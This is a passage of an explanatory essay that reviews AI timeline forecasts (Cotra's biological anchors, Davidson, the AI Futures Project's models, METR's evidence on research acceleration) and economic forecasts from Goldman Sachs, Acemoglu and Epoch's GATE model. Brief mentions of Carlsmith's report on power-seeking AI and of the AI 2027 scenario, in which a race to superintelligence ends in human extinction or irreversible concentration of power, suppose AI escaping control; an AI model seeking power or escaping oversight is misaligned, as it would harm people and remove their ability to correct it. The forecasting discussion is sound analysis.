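| 2035 | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1.6 × 10³¹ | $2.4 trillion | $32 billion |
| 2040 | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 3.9 × 10³⁰ | $153 billion | $181 billion |

On this path, transformative AI becomes affordable in 2040. A tenfold increase in the compute needed would delay it by only about two and a half years, because compute prices fall, algorithms improve and spending grows, all exponentially.

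The full model replaces the single compute requirement with a probability distribution over possible requirements. In 2040, $181 billion would buy the equivalent of 1.2 × 10³³ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, so the probability of transformative AI by then is the probability that the requirement is below that amount. Repeating this calculation for every year gave 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. The median was 2090 under her conservative assumptions and 2040 under her aggressive ones, according to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*.

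### What the critics said

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, called the biological anchors forecast the most informative available, but less trustworthy than climate models, which many experts had refined over decades. He reported that technical reviewers disagreed most about the horizon. A model that learns to write a good next sentence can produce a whole essay without being trained to write whole essays. If the important tasks can be split into short steps like this, short horizons are enough and the forecast is too late. In a later post, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defended the method as a way to set limits on the date of transformative AI.

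Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rejected the method altogether because he expected researchers to find new approaches that made comparisons with the brain irrelevant. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, illustrated the worry with a Victorian scientist who notices that the moon travels through space and predicts space travel for the year in which ships grow as large as the moon. The prediction fails because size was never the obstacle. Compute turned out to be a much better measure to extrapolate for AI, since progress after 2020 came largely from bigger training runs.

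The blogger nostalgebraist made a narrower objection, that an elaborate model could depend on one or two rough guesses. Nostalgebraist mainly meant the guess that hardware would keep improving, but the forecast for algorithms contained the more serious error.

### The 2022 revision

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 and raised her probability of it by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She based these changes on personal judgment and did not rerun the model.

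Cotra's most important reason was a lower bar for what counts as transformative. She had imagined AI that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research, but now thought that automating most AI research would be enough. If that automation sped up the field tenfold, building an AI scientist would take one year instead of ten. Programming also seemed learnable with short horizons, so she gave more weight to simply scaling up language models, whose horizon is about one second.

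She also corrected her estimate of how much compute a dollar bought in 2020. The correct figure was nearly ten times what she had assumed, which moves the 2040 path about two and a half years earlier.

A discovery about training data had the opposite effect and delayed Cotra's forecast. Cotra had assumed that a model with *N* parameters needs data in proportion to *N*^0.8, but in 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that data should grow in proportion to *N*. Cotra's method fixed the model's size by comparison with the brain, so the new rule increased the compute it needed. Some readers found this perverse, because DeepMind had shown how to get better models from the same compute. Their objection is good unless the brain does determine how large a model has to be.

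Others objected to the drop in yearly probability after 2040 in Cotra's new timeline. She gave 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050, so the probability added each year fell from 3.75 percentage points before 2040 to one point after it. She replied that spending could not keep growing so fast, and that progress would slow once spending leveled off. These readers accepted this but doubted that anyone could know the slowdown would come around 2040.

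### Which inputs proved wrong

In 2025, John Crox compared the model's inputs with data from Epoch. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Cotra had been fairly close on spending and the price of compute but had left out the growing length of training runs. The large error was in algorithms, which she expected to become 1.3 times as efficient each year, compared with Epoch's figure of 3.0 times. Over ten years, the first rate compounds to a factor of 14 and the second to 59,000. With only this rate changed, the path above reaches transformative AI in about 2030 instead of 2040.

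Cotra had warned readers that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of two or three years because researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark but not for transformative AI. Keeping the 16-month halving time would have given a factor of 1.7 a year, so her adjustment explains only about a third of the gap between her estimate and Epoch's. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like matching AlexNet. Epoch's figure is also uncertain, and Ho and colleagues' central estimate was twice as high.

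Sensitivity tests should have exposed the problem. Alexander had run one on Cotra's public spreadsheet in 2022, changing the weights of the anchors and assuming slower economic growth, a lower limit on spending, slower price declines and faster algorithms. The median moved only from 2052 to 2065. But the faster algorithms partly offset the other changes, which hid how much the forecast depended on each assumption. Marius Hobbhahn, of the evaluator Apollo Research, pointed out that Cotra had entered the key growth rates as single values. Using ranges would have widened the forecast and put more probability on early dates.

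The anchors are harder to judge. At Epoch's rate of algorithmic progress, the 2025 training run for Grok 4 was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, ten times the lifetime anchor's median. Grok 4 was not transformative, which counts against that anchor. Alexander argues that METR's time horizons also rule out the shortest training horizons, because models have long been able to do tasks that take people seconds. But METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, while Cotra's horizon concerns the length of the examples it trains on. Models trained mostly to predict the next word can complete far longer tasks, so short training horizons may still be enough for transformative AI.

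### Davidson's and Carlsmith's reports

Tom Davidson's 2021 report on semi-informative priors leaves out brains and benchmarks. It treats the years since AI research began in 1956 as failed attempts at AGI and asks how likely the next attempts are to succeed. If the chance of success in the first year was *f* and *n* years have failed, the chance of success within *m* more years is:

*m*/(1/*f* − 1 + *n* + *m*)

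With *f* at 1 in 300, the 64 failures up to 2019 imply a 4% chance by 2036. Davidson also counted attempts by the amount of research and compute instead of by years. Both were growing quickly, which meant many more attempts in the near future, and his central estimate was 8%. The method is a useful check on confident forecasts, but *f* is chosen by judgment, and the result doesn't depend on what AI has learned to do.

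Davidson's January 2023 report on takeoff speeds extended Cotra's model by making progress in hardware and algorithms depend on investment and labor, including the labor of AI systems, instead of following fixed trends. The resulting feedback, in which AI speeds up AI research, moved the median for AGI from 2053 to 2043. Davidson's best guess was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to all of them. When Crox entered Epoch's numbers, the model predicted AGI in 2030.

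Carlsmith's 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, focuses more on the risk from AI than on when advanced AI will arrive. Multiplying the probabilities of its six steps gives about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070, compared with the superforecasters' 1%. Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, called the calculation a "Multiple Stage Fallacy," in which a forecaster makes almost any outcome look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps and doubting each one.

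Carlsmith made each step's probability conditional on the earlier steps, which is the correct way to multiply them. Small changes to these probabilities can still change the total considerably, and raising each of the first five by ten percentage points would take it from 5% to 12%. In 2022, Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10%.

### Reviewers and an essay contest

Open Philanthropy's large reports typically took more than a year, including a long final stage of expert review. Cotra published her draft, its Python model and a spreadsheet for comment, and the foundation kept a public folder of reviews. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* introduces the economist David Roodman's review, which mainly criticized how the draft combined its different approaches. Outsiders such as Crox could find the error in algorithmic progress because Cotra had published her inputs.

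In March 2023, Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 for essays on either the probability of AGI by 2043 or the probability of existential catastrophe from losing control of AGI if it arrived by 2070 (Open Philanthropy, 2023). A panel of anonymous staff judged the essays, giving two thirds of the marks for changing a judge's beliefs and the rest for clarifying the concepts. The judges' own probabilities ranged from about 10% to 45% on the first question and 5% to 50% on the second.

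Schukraft reports in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the contest drew 135 entries. Two essays won first prizes of $50,000. One argued that financial markets did not expect advanced AI within 30 years, and the other argued that human evolution is no evidence that AI will suddenly escape its training. The other four winners also argued for less risk than many in the field expected. A separate $75,000 went to FRI for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the foundation considered the best recent challenge to its views.

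Schukraft, who organized the contest, said that the winning essays had not moved the judges' views "a ton". He thought it natural for the best challenges to come from people more skeptical of AI risk than the foundation. But an essay arguing for AGI by 2030 would have challenged the panel just as much, since none of its members put the chance of AGI by 2043 above about 45%. Yudkowsky said the result was predictable, because an institution that wants to seem daring rewards critics who push it further in the direction it already leans. He thought the foundation leaned toward later dates and lower risk. Outsiders don't know how many of the 135 entries argued for shorter timelines or greater danger, so they can't tell whether the judges favored skeptics or received few good essays from the other side.

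### Whether a funder should forecast for itself

A funder's staff can study exactly the question its grants depend on, and can spend years on it without needing an academic journal to accept the work. Open Philanthropy's staff also predicted one important input, the cost of the largest training run, better than superforecasters, an obvious alternative to in-house research. Cotra forecast a $1 billion training run by 2025. Two years later, the superforecasters in FRI's tournament expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024 and only $100 million in 2030, according to a participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post.

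The main argument against Open Philanthropy doing its own forecasting research is that people who want its money have reason to accept its conclusions. Yudkowsky recalls Open Philanthropy staff telling him that Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports represented the views that would determine MIRI's chances of a grant. Someone who replied to him, also from memory, disputed this, saying that many staff had expected AI to arrive earlier and be more dangerous than the reports forecast, and that most of the AI safety money had gone to work aimed at such scenarios.

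The public record partly supports each of them. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Cotra wrote that her conclusions were not yet the foundation's "institutional view". By the time of the contest, however, Open Philanthropy was telling entrants that its published work on AI broadly represented the panel's views. Applicants had good reason to treat the reports as a guide to what the funder believed, whatever individual staff thought.

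Funders may also favor research that justifies their strategy. A funder of AI safety work would benefit most from finding that AI is close and dangerous, yet Cotra's forecast erred toward later dates. A wish to look reasonable better explains that error. In her 2022 update, Cotra worried that a large revision would make people doubt her earlier judgment, which gave her a reason to change her forecast too little. She also noted a pressure in the other direction, because her social circle often criticized her timelines as too long and almost never as too short. Outside judges might have helped with both problems. Schukraft said the foundation had considered them for the contest but decided that outsiders could not easily represent its point of view.

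The reports' main contributors have since left. Karnofsky took leave in 2023 to work on AI safety standards and later joined Anthropic. Carlsmith also joined Anthropic, Davidson moved to the research nonprofit Forethought, and Cotra moved to METR. Coefficient Giving still uses quantitative forecasts, often with numbers from Epoch.

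## The AI Futures Project's scenarios and timelines model

Davidson's feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research, is also central to the AI Futures Project's dated scenarios and its timelines model.

### How the group writes a scenario

Kokotajlo, who directs the group, writes scenarios forward from the present, asking at each step what is most likely to happen next. Supplements give the calculations behind the story. One supplement to *AI 2027* forecast how quickly AI would go from automating programming to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly every cognitive task. The group's *AI 2040*, from July 2026, has supplements on computing power, economic growth and ways to verify an international agreement. *AI 2040* also draws on tabletop exercises and conversations with staff at AI companies.

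*AI 2040* describes the future the group wants, in which the world delays superintelligence until 2040. In *AI 2027*, the scenario it feared, a fictional American company called OpenBrain fully automates its programming in early 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of the year. The race to build superintelligence ends in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

The title made the forecast look firmer than it was. Alexander, who worked on the scenario, wrote on Astral Codex Ten at the time that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028. Other team members had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning events had about a one-in-five chance of moving at least that quickly.

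The group kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the single most likely year. The most likely year can come before the median because delays can be very long. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to 2026, 22% to 2027, 18% to 2028 and smaller amounts to each year after that. Then 2027 is the most likely year, but the chance that the event happens by the end of 2027 is only 32%.

Writing forward can also make a story move too fast, as one reader pointed out to the group. If each of ten steps will most likely take one month but takes two on average because some take much longer, a writer who gives every step its most likely length will have the story take ten months instead of about twenty.

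### titotal's criticism of the first model

The dates in *AI 2027* were based partly on a model that extended METR's time horizons until AI could replace programmers. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, examines the model's code, which is about 300 lines long.

The main objection was to the growth curve. The model allowed for superexponential growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. The argument for such a curve is that an AI able to do month-long projects may need few new skills for year-long ones. But the curve has a strange property. If the first doubling takes *d* months and each later one takes 10% less time, then *n* doublings take:

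10*d*(1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

The total never exceeds 10*d*, however large *n* is. With a first doubling of five months, the horizon becomes infinite within 50 months, whether it starts at one second or one hour. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the choice of curve, and much less than one would expect on the current ability of AI. titotal also objected that the model treated some of its most influential inputs as if their values were certain.

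Lifland, who had checked a draft of the critique for errors, accepted some of the objections and changed the model's documentation. He had already released an updated model on June 8, eleven days before the critique appeared, but titotal thought most of the objections still applied to it. Lifland maintained that the model was the "least bad" one available, and that publishing it let other people find its faults. titotal wanted a model to have a strong conceptual justification or a record of fitting real data before anyone used it to make decisions.

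Other commentators were similarly divided. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to titotal, agreed that the curve was unjustified, and its writer had set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero when running the simulation. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the critique useful but thought titotal demanded too close a fit to past data in places.

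On the curve, titotal had the stronger argument. Even Lifland did not fully trust the model's output, which was December 2028 for AI that could outperform human programmers. His own median was 2030.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The group replaced the first model with the AI Futures Model in December 2025. Its main milestone is the automated coder, AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The calculation runs roughly as follows:

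1. Start from the effective compute of today's best models (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and its growth rate.
2. Estimate how the time horizon rises with effective compute, and choose the horizon that an automated coder would need. Together these give the effective compute required.
3. Add the coding work that AI does to the work of human programmers, and estimate how much faster research goes as a result.
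4. Use the faster research to raise effective compute, which makes the AI more useful in the next round.
5. Repeat with many different draws of the uncertain inputs.

AI systems with good research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, follow the automated coder. The group's next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The milestone after that is top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

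Steps 3 and 4 are the feedback, which can speed up the work. Suppose a milestone would take 24 months at the speed of human researchers. If AI assistance raises the pace linearly with progress, from normal speed at the start to three times normal at the end, the work takes 24 × ln(3)/2, or about 13 months.

### Revisions since *AI 2027*

| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion is 2028 |
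| December 2025 | The new model puts full coding automation about three years later than the old one did |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Dates move slightly earlier; Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Everyone on the forecasting team expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

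In December 2025, the group moved its dates later, mainly because it now expected AI to speed up research less before fully automating coding. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) then found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace on quantitative measures. At that pace, the 21 months from the scenario's publication to January 2027 become 32, so the takeoff would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. AI's speedup of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that point.

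In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* cut the assumed doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 to 4 months. It also lowered the 80%-reliability horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one. The table shows the separate effect of each change, assuming a starting horizon of 1.5 hours (the record in April 2026), a working year of 2,000 hours and no feedback from AI research.

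| Horizon needed | First doubling takes | If every doubling takes as long | If each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.5 months | 66 months (late 2031) | 39 months (mid-2029) |
| 1 year | 5.5 months | 57 months (early 2031) | 37 months (spring 2029) |
| 3 years | 4 months | 48 months (spring 2030) | 29 months (autumn 2028) |
| 1 year | 4 months | 42 months (autumn 2029) | 27 months (mid-2028) |

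Cutting the required time horizon to a third brings the forecast date forward by at most nine months. The shape of the curve affects the date far more, and nobody can yet tell from the data which shape is right.

This weakness was one reason for the next revision. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other ways to set the requirement. One uses the revenue of the leading AI developer, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's capability index. The other, which they preferred, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

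In the simplest version of the uplift method, (uplift − 1) doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's central guesses were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling every 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Growth in (uplift − 1) from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028 for the automated coder.

Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would move the date to November 2027. But people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. A METR study measured uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought these figures were too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. A starting uplift of 1.04, combined with Kokotajlo's other guesses, gives a date of April 2030.

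Kokotajlo was struck that he got nearly the same date from time horizons, uplift and revenue, and this made him a little more confident. The agreement is modest evidence because he chose the inputs for all three. The group acknowledged that its members may have favored numbers that confirmed their existing beliefs.

### The November revision

In November, METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the model had given less than a 4% chance of that, even when run with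 Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group.

Making progress 1.7 times as fast takes much more than staff working 1.7 times as fast. If half of all progress comes from bigger computers, and AI has not sped up that half, algorithms would have to improve 2.4 times as fast. If the speed of research rises with the square root of the labor put into it, that takes nearly six times as much labor. The group had underestimated how much AI helps research before it can do all the coding, an estimate it had lowered a year before.

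Lifland and colleagues then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, using several methods:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Keep only the simulated futures that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
| Extend recent gains in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
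| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

They also gave a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

The first method needs the most caution. With Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than 4% of simulated futures would pass the filter. A share that low may mean the model is built wrongly, in which case the futures that pass are also a poor guide. The dates were later when the futures also had to match an estimated acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026. The group looked for the error in its model but reached no firm conclusion.

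All five methods also depend on evidence about one company, much of which outsiders can't check. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to interpret what they had seen.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, made two further objections. First, METR's evidence is about automating AI research, so it does not show whether a superhuman AI researcher could quickly become superhuman at everything else. People with long timelines often expect that step to be slow because it needs data from outside AI research. Second, Anthropic may have sped up partly because it had more chips for experiments, in which case AI would account for less of the speedup.

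Davidson partly agreed. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he called the evidence a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect an intelligence explosion afterward. An intelligence explosion requires the feedback loop to keep accelerating even with fixed compute.

### Why a six-week delay became two or three days

On November 30, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The next day, Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, but thought this estimate was slightly too low.

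The estimate is so small because the timelines model assumes research continues during the delay. Anthropic's staff can keep running experiments and improving algorithms with the AI models they already have. When the large training run starts, it benefits from six more weeks of improvements. The main loss is the help the new AI model would have given researchers in the meantime.

Suppose the new model would have raised the pace of progress from 1.7 to 1.8 times normal. Over 42 days without it, Anthropic would lose 42 × 0.1, or 4.2, days of progress at normal speed, and would make that up in about 2.3 days at the faster pace.

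The group's model gives much longer delays for measures that interfere with research itself:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before using any new model for AI research | 2 weeks to a superhuman AI researcher, 4 weeks to TED-AI |
| The same wait, set at 60 to 90 days | 2 months to a superhuman AI researcher, 3.5–5 months to TED-AI |
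| Cap of 15% on the compute used for capabilities research | About a year to the intelligence explosion |

The waits apply to every new model, and each wait slows the research that produces the next model, so the delays add up. Two outside researchers, Gould and Bostock (2026), got similar results from the group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and they too attributed the small effect to research continuing with a model only slightly behind the newest. The cap instead limits the share of compute a company can spend on capabilities research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of a company that spends 64% of its compute on this research, so a 15% limit would cut the research compute by about three quarters.

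*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate of a two- or three-day delay, because a company can give up much of its lead over competitors without much changing when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland wants a full pause in AI research, so a small number suits his argument, but it follows directly from the assumption that research continues at full speed. A reader of the post noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. If so, capabilities research would slow down and the delay would be longer than Lifland estimates.

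## Economic forecasts from banks, consultancies and research institutes

A date for automating AI research does not tell a company or a finance ministry what will happen to growth, wages or profits. Banks and consultancies forecast these for their clients. They usually start from today's jobs instead of from trends in AI:

1. List the tasks in each occupation.
2. Judge which of them AI can do.
3. Estimate how much AI saves on each task and how many businesses will use it.
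4. Add up the savings across the economy to get a change in productivity or GDP.

### Goldman Sachs's 2023 estimate

Goldman Sachs published a prominent forecast of AI's economic effects in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues (2023) used work tasks from O*NET, a US database of more than 900 occupations. They judged that AI could do 13 of O*NET's 39 kinds of work activity, such as processing information and scheduling, up to a difficulty of 4 on a 7-point scale. Calculating the interest cost of financing a new building is rated 4, and analyzing the cost of medical care at all US hospitals is rated 6. They also assumed that AI could not automate jobs done largely outdoors or by physical labor.

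On these assumptions, AI could automate about 25% of US work. The share was 46% in office and administrative support and 6% in construction. The economists then sorted jobs by how much of the work AI could do:

| Share of the job AI can do | Assumed effect | Share of US employment |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | AI replaces the worker | 7% |
| 10% to 49% | AI makes the worker more productive | 63% |
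| Under 10% | None | 30% |

They assumed that most of the replaced workers would find new jobs that were only slightly less productive. Together, these effects added about 1.5 percentage points a year to the growth of labor productivity (output per unit of labor) for ten years, which compounds to 16%. The ten years begin when about half of businesses have adopted generative AI, and the forecast gives no date for that. The productivity booms from electric motors and personal computers began about 20 years after each was invented.

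Replacing workers contributes little to the 1.5 points. When the economists assumed that AI replaced nobody, they still got 1.2 points. Most of the forecast therefore depends on how much more productive AI makes people who keep their jobs. The economists took that number from five studies of firms that had adopted earlier kinds of AI, not from the list of tasks. Worker productivity at those firms typically grew 2 to 3 points a year faster. Hatzius and colleagues acknowledged that such results were hard to extrapolate to generative AI. Firms that adopt a technology early may also be better run than others, in which case the studies would overstate AI's effect.

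The result is sensitive to the other inputs too. Lowering the difficulty limit from 4 to 2 cuts the gain to 0.3 points a year, and raising the limit to 6 increases the gain to 2.9 points. If the same total gain takes 20 years to arrive instead of 10, the yearly gain is about half as large.

The headline figure was a 7% rise in annual global GDP, or almost $7 trillion. The economists calculated it by extending the US calculation to other countries, which gave an average gain of 1.4 percentage points a year. That gain compounds to 15% over ten years, about twice the headline figure, and the report does not explain the difference. It also states that the findings were too uncertain to include in the bank's baseline economic forecasts.

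### How Acemoglu got a far smaller number

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, used a similar framework in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated the effect on total factor productivity (TFP), which is output for a given amount of both labor and capital. A critical essay, *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, points out that his complicated task model reduces to a very simple formula:

rise in TFP = share of GDP from tasks affected by AI × average cost saving

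Acemoglu counted about 20% of work as exposed to AI, and assumed that businesses would find it profitable to automate 23% of that within ten years. Experiments with AI assistants suggested a saving of about 27% of labor costs on each task, or 14.4% of total costs. The calculation is:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

Total factor productivity would be 0.66% higher after ten years, an increase of about 0.07 percentage points a year. If businesses also invested enough for capital to keep pace with output, output would rise by about 1.2%, roughly one-thirteenth of Goldman's 16%.

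Goldman and Acemoglu start from similar shares of exposed work, 25% and 20%, so differences in what they think AI can do explain little of the gap between their forecasts, and differences in how they treat adoption explain more. Acemoglu counted only tasks that would be profitable to automate within a decade, while Goldman's forecast period begins after half of businesses have adopted AI. If Acemoglu had counted all exposed tasks, his TFP gain would have been 2.9%.

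The other important input is the gain per worker. Acemoglu assumes a one-time saving of 27%, and only on the affected tasks. A worker whose productivity grows 2 points a year faster for ten years, as in the studies Goldman used, becomes 22% more productive at the whole job.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu left out the most important ways AI could affect the economy, above all by speeding up research. It claims that even a modest increase in the number of fields that rely on computing for their advances could double productivity growth. This is a good objection to treating 0.66% as AI's total effect, but it matters less if the number is an estimate of the effect of automating existing tasks over ten years.

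Both forecasts also hold AI's abilities constant at roughly their 2023 level. METR has since measured time horizons of up to 27 hours on checkable technical tasks, so at least Goldman's limit on task difficulty looks out of date for such tasks.

### McKinsey and other estimates

The consultancy McKinsey's 2023 report *The economic potential of generative AI* estimated that the technology could be worth $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year. This total is the combined benefit of 63 business uses, such as answering customers' questions and writing software, if companies around the world adopted them. It measures potential value to businesses and doesn't forecast GDP in any particular year, so nobody can check whether it came true. For the whole economy, the report estimated that generative AI could add 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points to annual labor productivity growth through 2040.

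*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collects several more estimates. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel started from tasks that GPT-4 could do with supporting software and estimated that AI would add 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year to TFP growth, at least seven times Acemoglu's figure. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labor productivity growth in countries highly exposed to it. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, expected AI to raise GDP by only 1.5% by 2035.

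### Goldman's later forecasts and the evidence from 2026

In October 2023, Goldman Sachs added AI to its long-term growth forecasts, but with a much smaller boost than its spring report had suggested. The bank expected AI to add 0.1 percentage points to US growth in 2027 and 0.4 points in 2034, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Goldman Lifts US Global Long Term Growth Forecasts on AI Boost* (2023). Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* still assumes that AI could eventually automate about 25% of work in advanced economies. The boost is smaller because Goldman expects companies to take many years to adopt AI.

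If the boost rises evenly between those two years, AI will have added about 2% to US GDP by the end of 2034. Acemoglu's estimate for roughly the same decade is 1.2%. The two forecasts are much closer for the mid-2030s than their best-known numbers are.

Goldman has kept to this schedule. Goldman Sachs' *What Is the US Economy's Potential Growth Rate?* (2025) expected the economy's capacity to grow by 2.1% a year from 2025 to 2029, then faster early in the next decade as AI contributes more. Goldman Sachs' *US GDP Growth Is Projected to Outperform Economist Forecasts in 2026* (2026) forecast growth of 2.5% for 2026, compared with a consensus of 2.1%, mainly because it expected tax cuts to replace the drag from tariffs. That 0.4-point gap for a single year, mostly over taxes and tariffs, is four times the effect Goldman expects from AI in 2027, so GDP figures alone will not show whether the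 2027 forecast was right.

In June 2026, Goldman's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, was optimistic about AI's effect on growth even as the war with Iran dimmed the global outlook (Fitzgerald and Massoud, 2026, *Goldman's chief economist optimistic on AI impact on growth*). But by October, the bank thought AI's boost to the US economy was close to its peak (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*). This view and the forecast of a larger boost in 2034 could both be right, because building data centers adds to GDP while construction spending is rising, whereas productivity gains come later, when businesses use the AI that runs in them.

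There was still little evidence of those later gains. Lichtenberg also reported that Torsten Slok, of the investment firm Apollo, had found "zero financial payoff" from AI outside Big Tech. Slok's finding does not refute Goldman's forecast, because Goldman had not expected a measurable effect on GDP before 2027. But it makes the forecast harder to rely on, since companies that see no payoff have less reason to keep adopting AI.

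Adoption started from a low base in 2024, when generative AI assisted an estimated 3.35% of US working hours. The evidence on jobs is mixed. Karger and colleagues cite a study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the US occupations most exposed to AI. A Danish study found a similar fall, but one not linked to whether firms had adopted AI.

### GATE, a model in which AI pays for more AI

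The task method treats AI as a one-time improvement. Epoch AI's GATE model, released in March 2025, makes AI's abilities depend on how much the world spends on them. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a loop:

1. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips and research on hardware and algorithms.
2. Spending on chips and research raises effective compute.
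3. Some of the compute trains larger models, which can automate more tasks. The rest runs "digital workers" that do the automated tasks.
4. Digital workers, people and capital produce output together.
5. The planner reinvests part of the extra output in AI, and the loop repeats.

The planner tries to maximize lifetime consumption and, with the default settings, knows in advance how much compute automation will take. It therefore invests heavily before AI generates any income. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so reaching full automation even a few years sooner can justify enormous spending.

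Economists often doubt that automation can cause very fast growth because the tasks that remain hold everything else back, which they call a Baumol effect. GATE includes this effect through a number, *ρ*, that measures how easily one task can substitute for another. A simplified version shows how it works. If AI does a fraction *f* of tasks in unlimited quantity, and everyone moves to the remaining tasks, the economy's effective labor can grow to at most:

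(1 − *f*)^(1/*ρ* − 1) times its original level

If nobody moves, the exponent is 1/*ρ*. With Epoch's default *ρ* of −0.65, the limits are:

| Tasks automated | Limit if workers move | Limit if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 5.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 90% | 345 times | 35 times |

The remaining tasks limit growth, but the limit is high. A 2.5-fold increase over five years would mean growth of 20% a year, if capital kept pace. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth in the full model can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and that it passes 30% when AI has automated about 50% to 70%.

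Potlogea and Ho then tried to slow growth in the model with three optional features. In one, AI developers capture only part of the value of their research. In another, investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and in the third, displaced workers can't change tasks. With all three switched on, growth was still 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, comparable to the fastest growth in East Asia in the 20th century.

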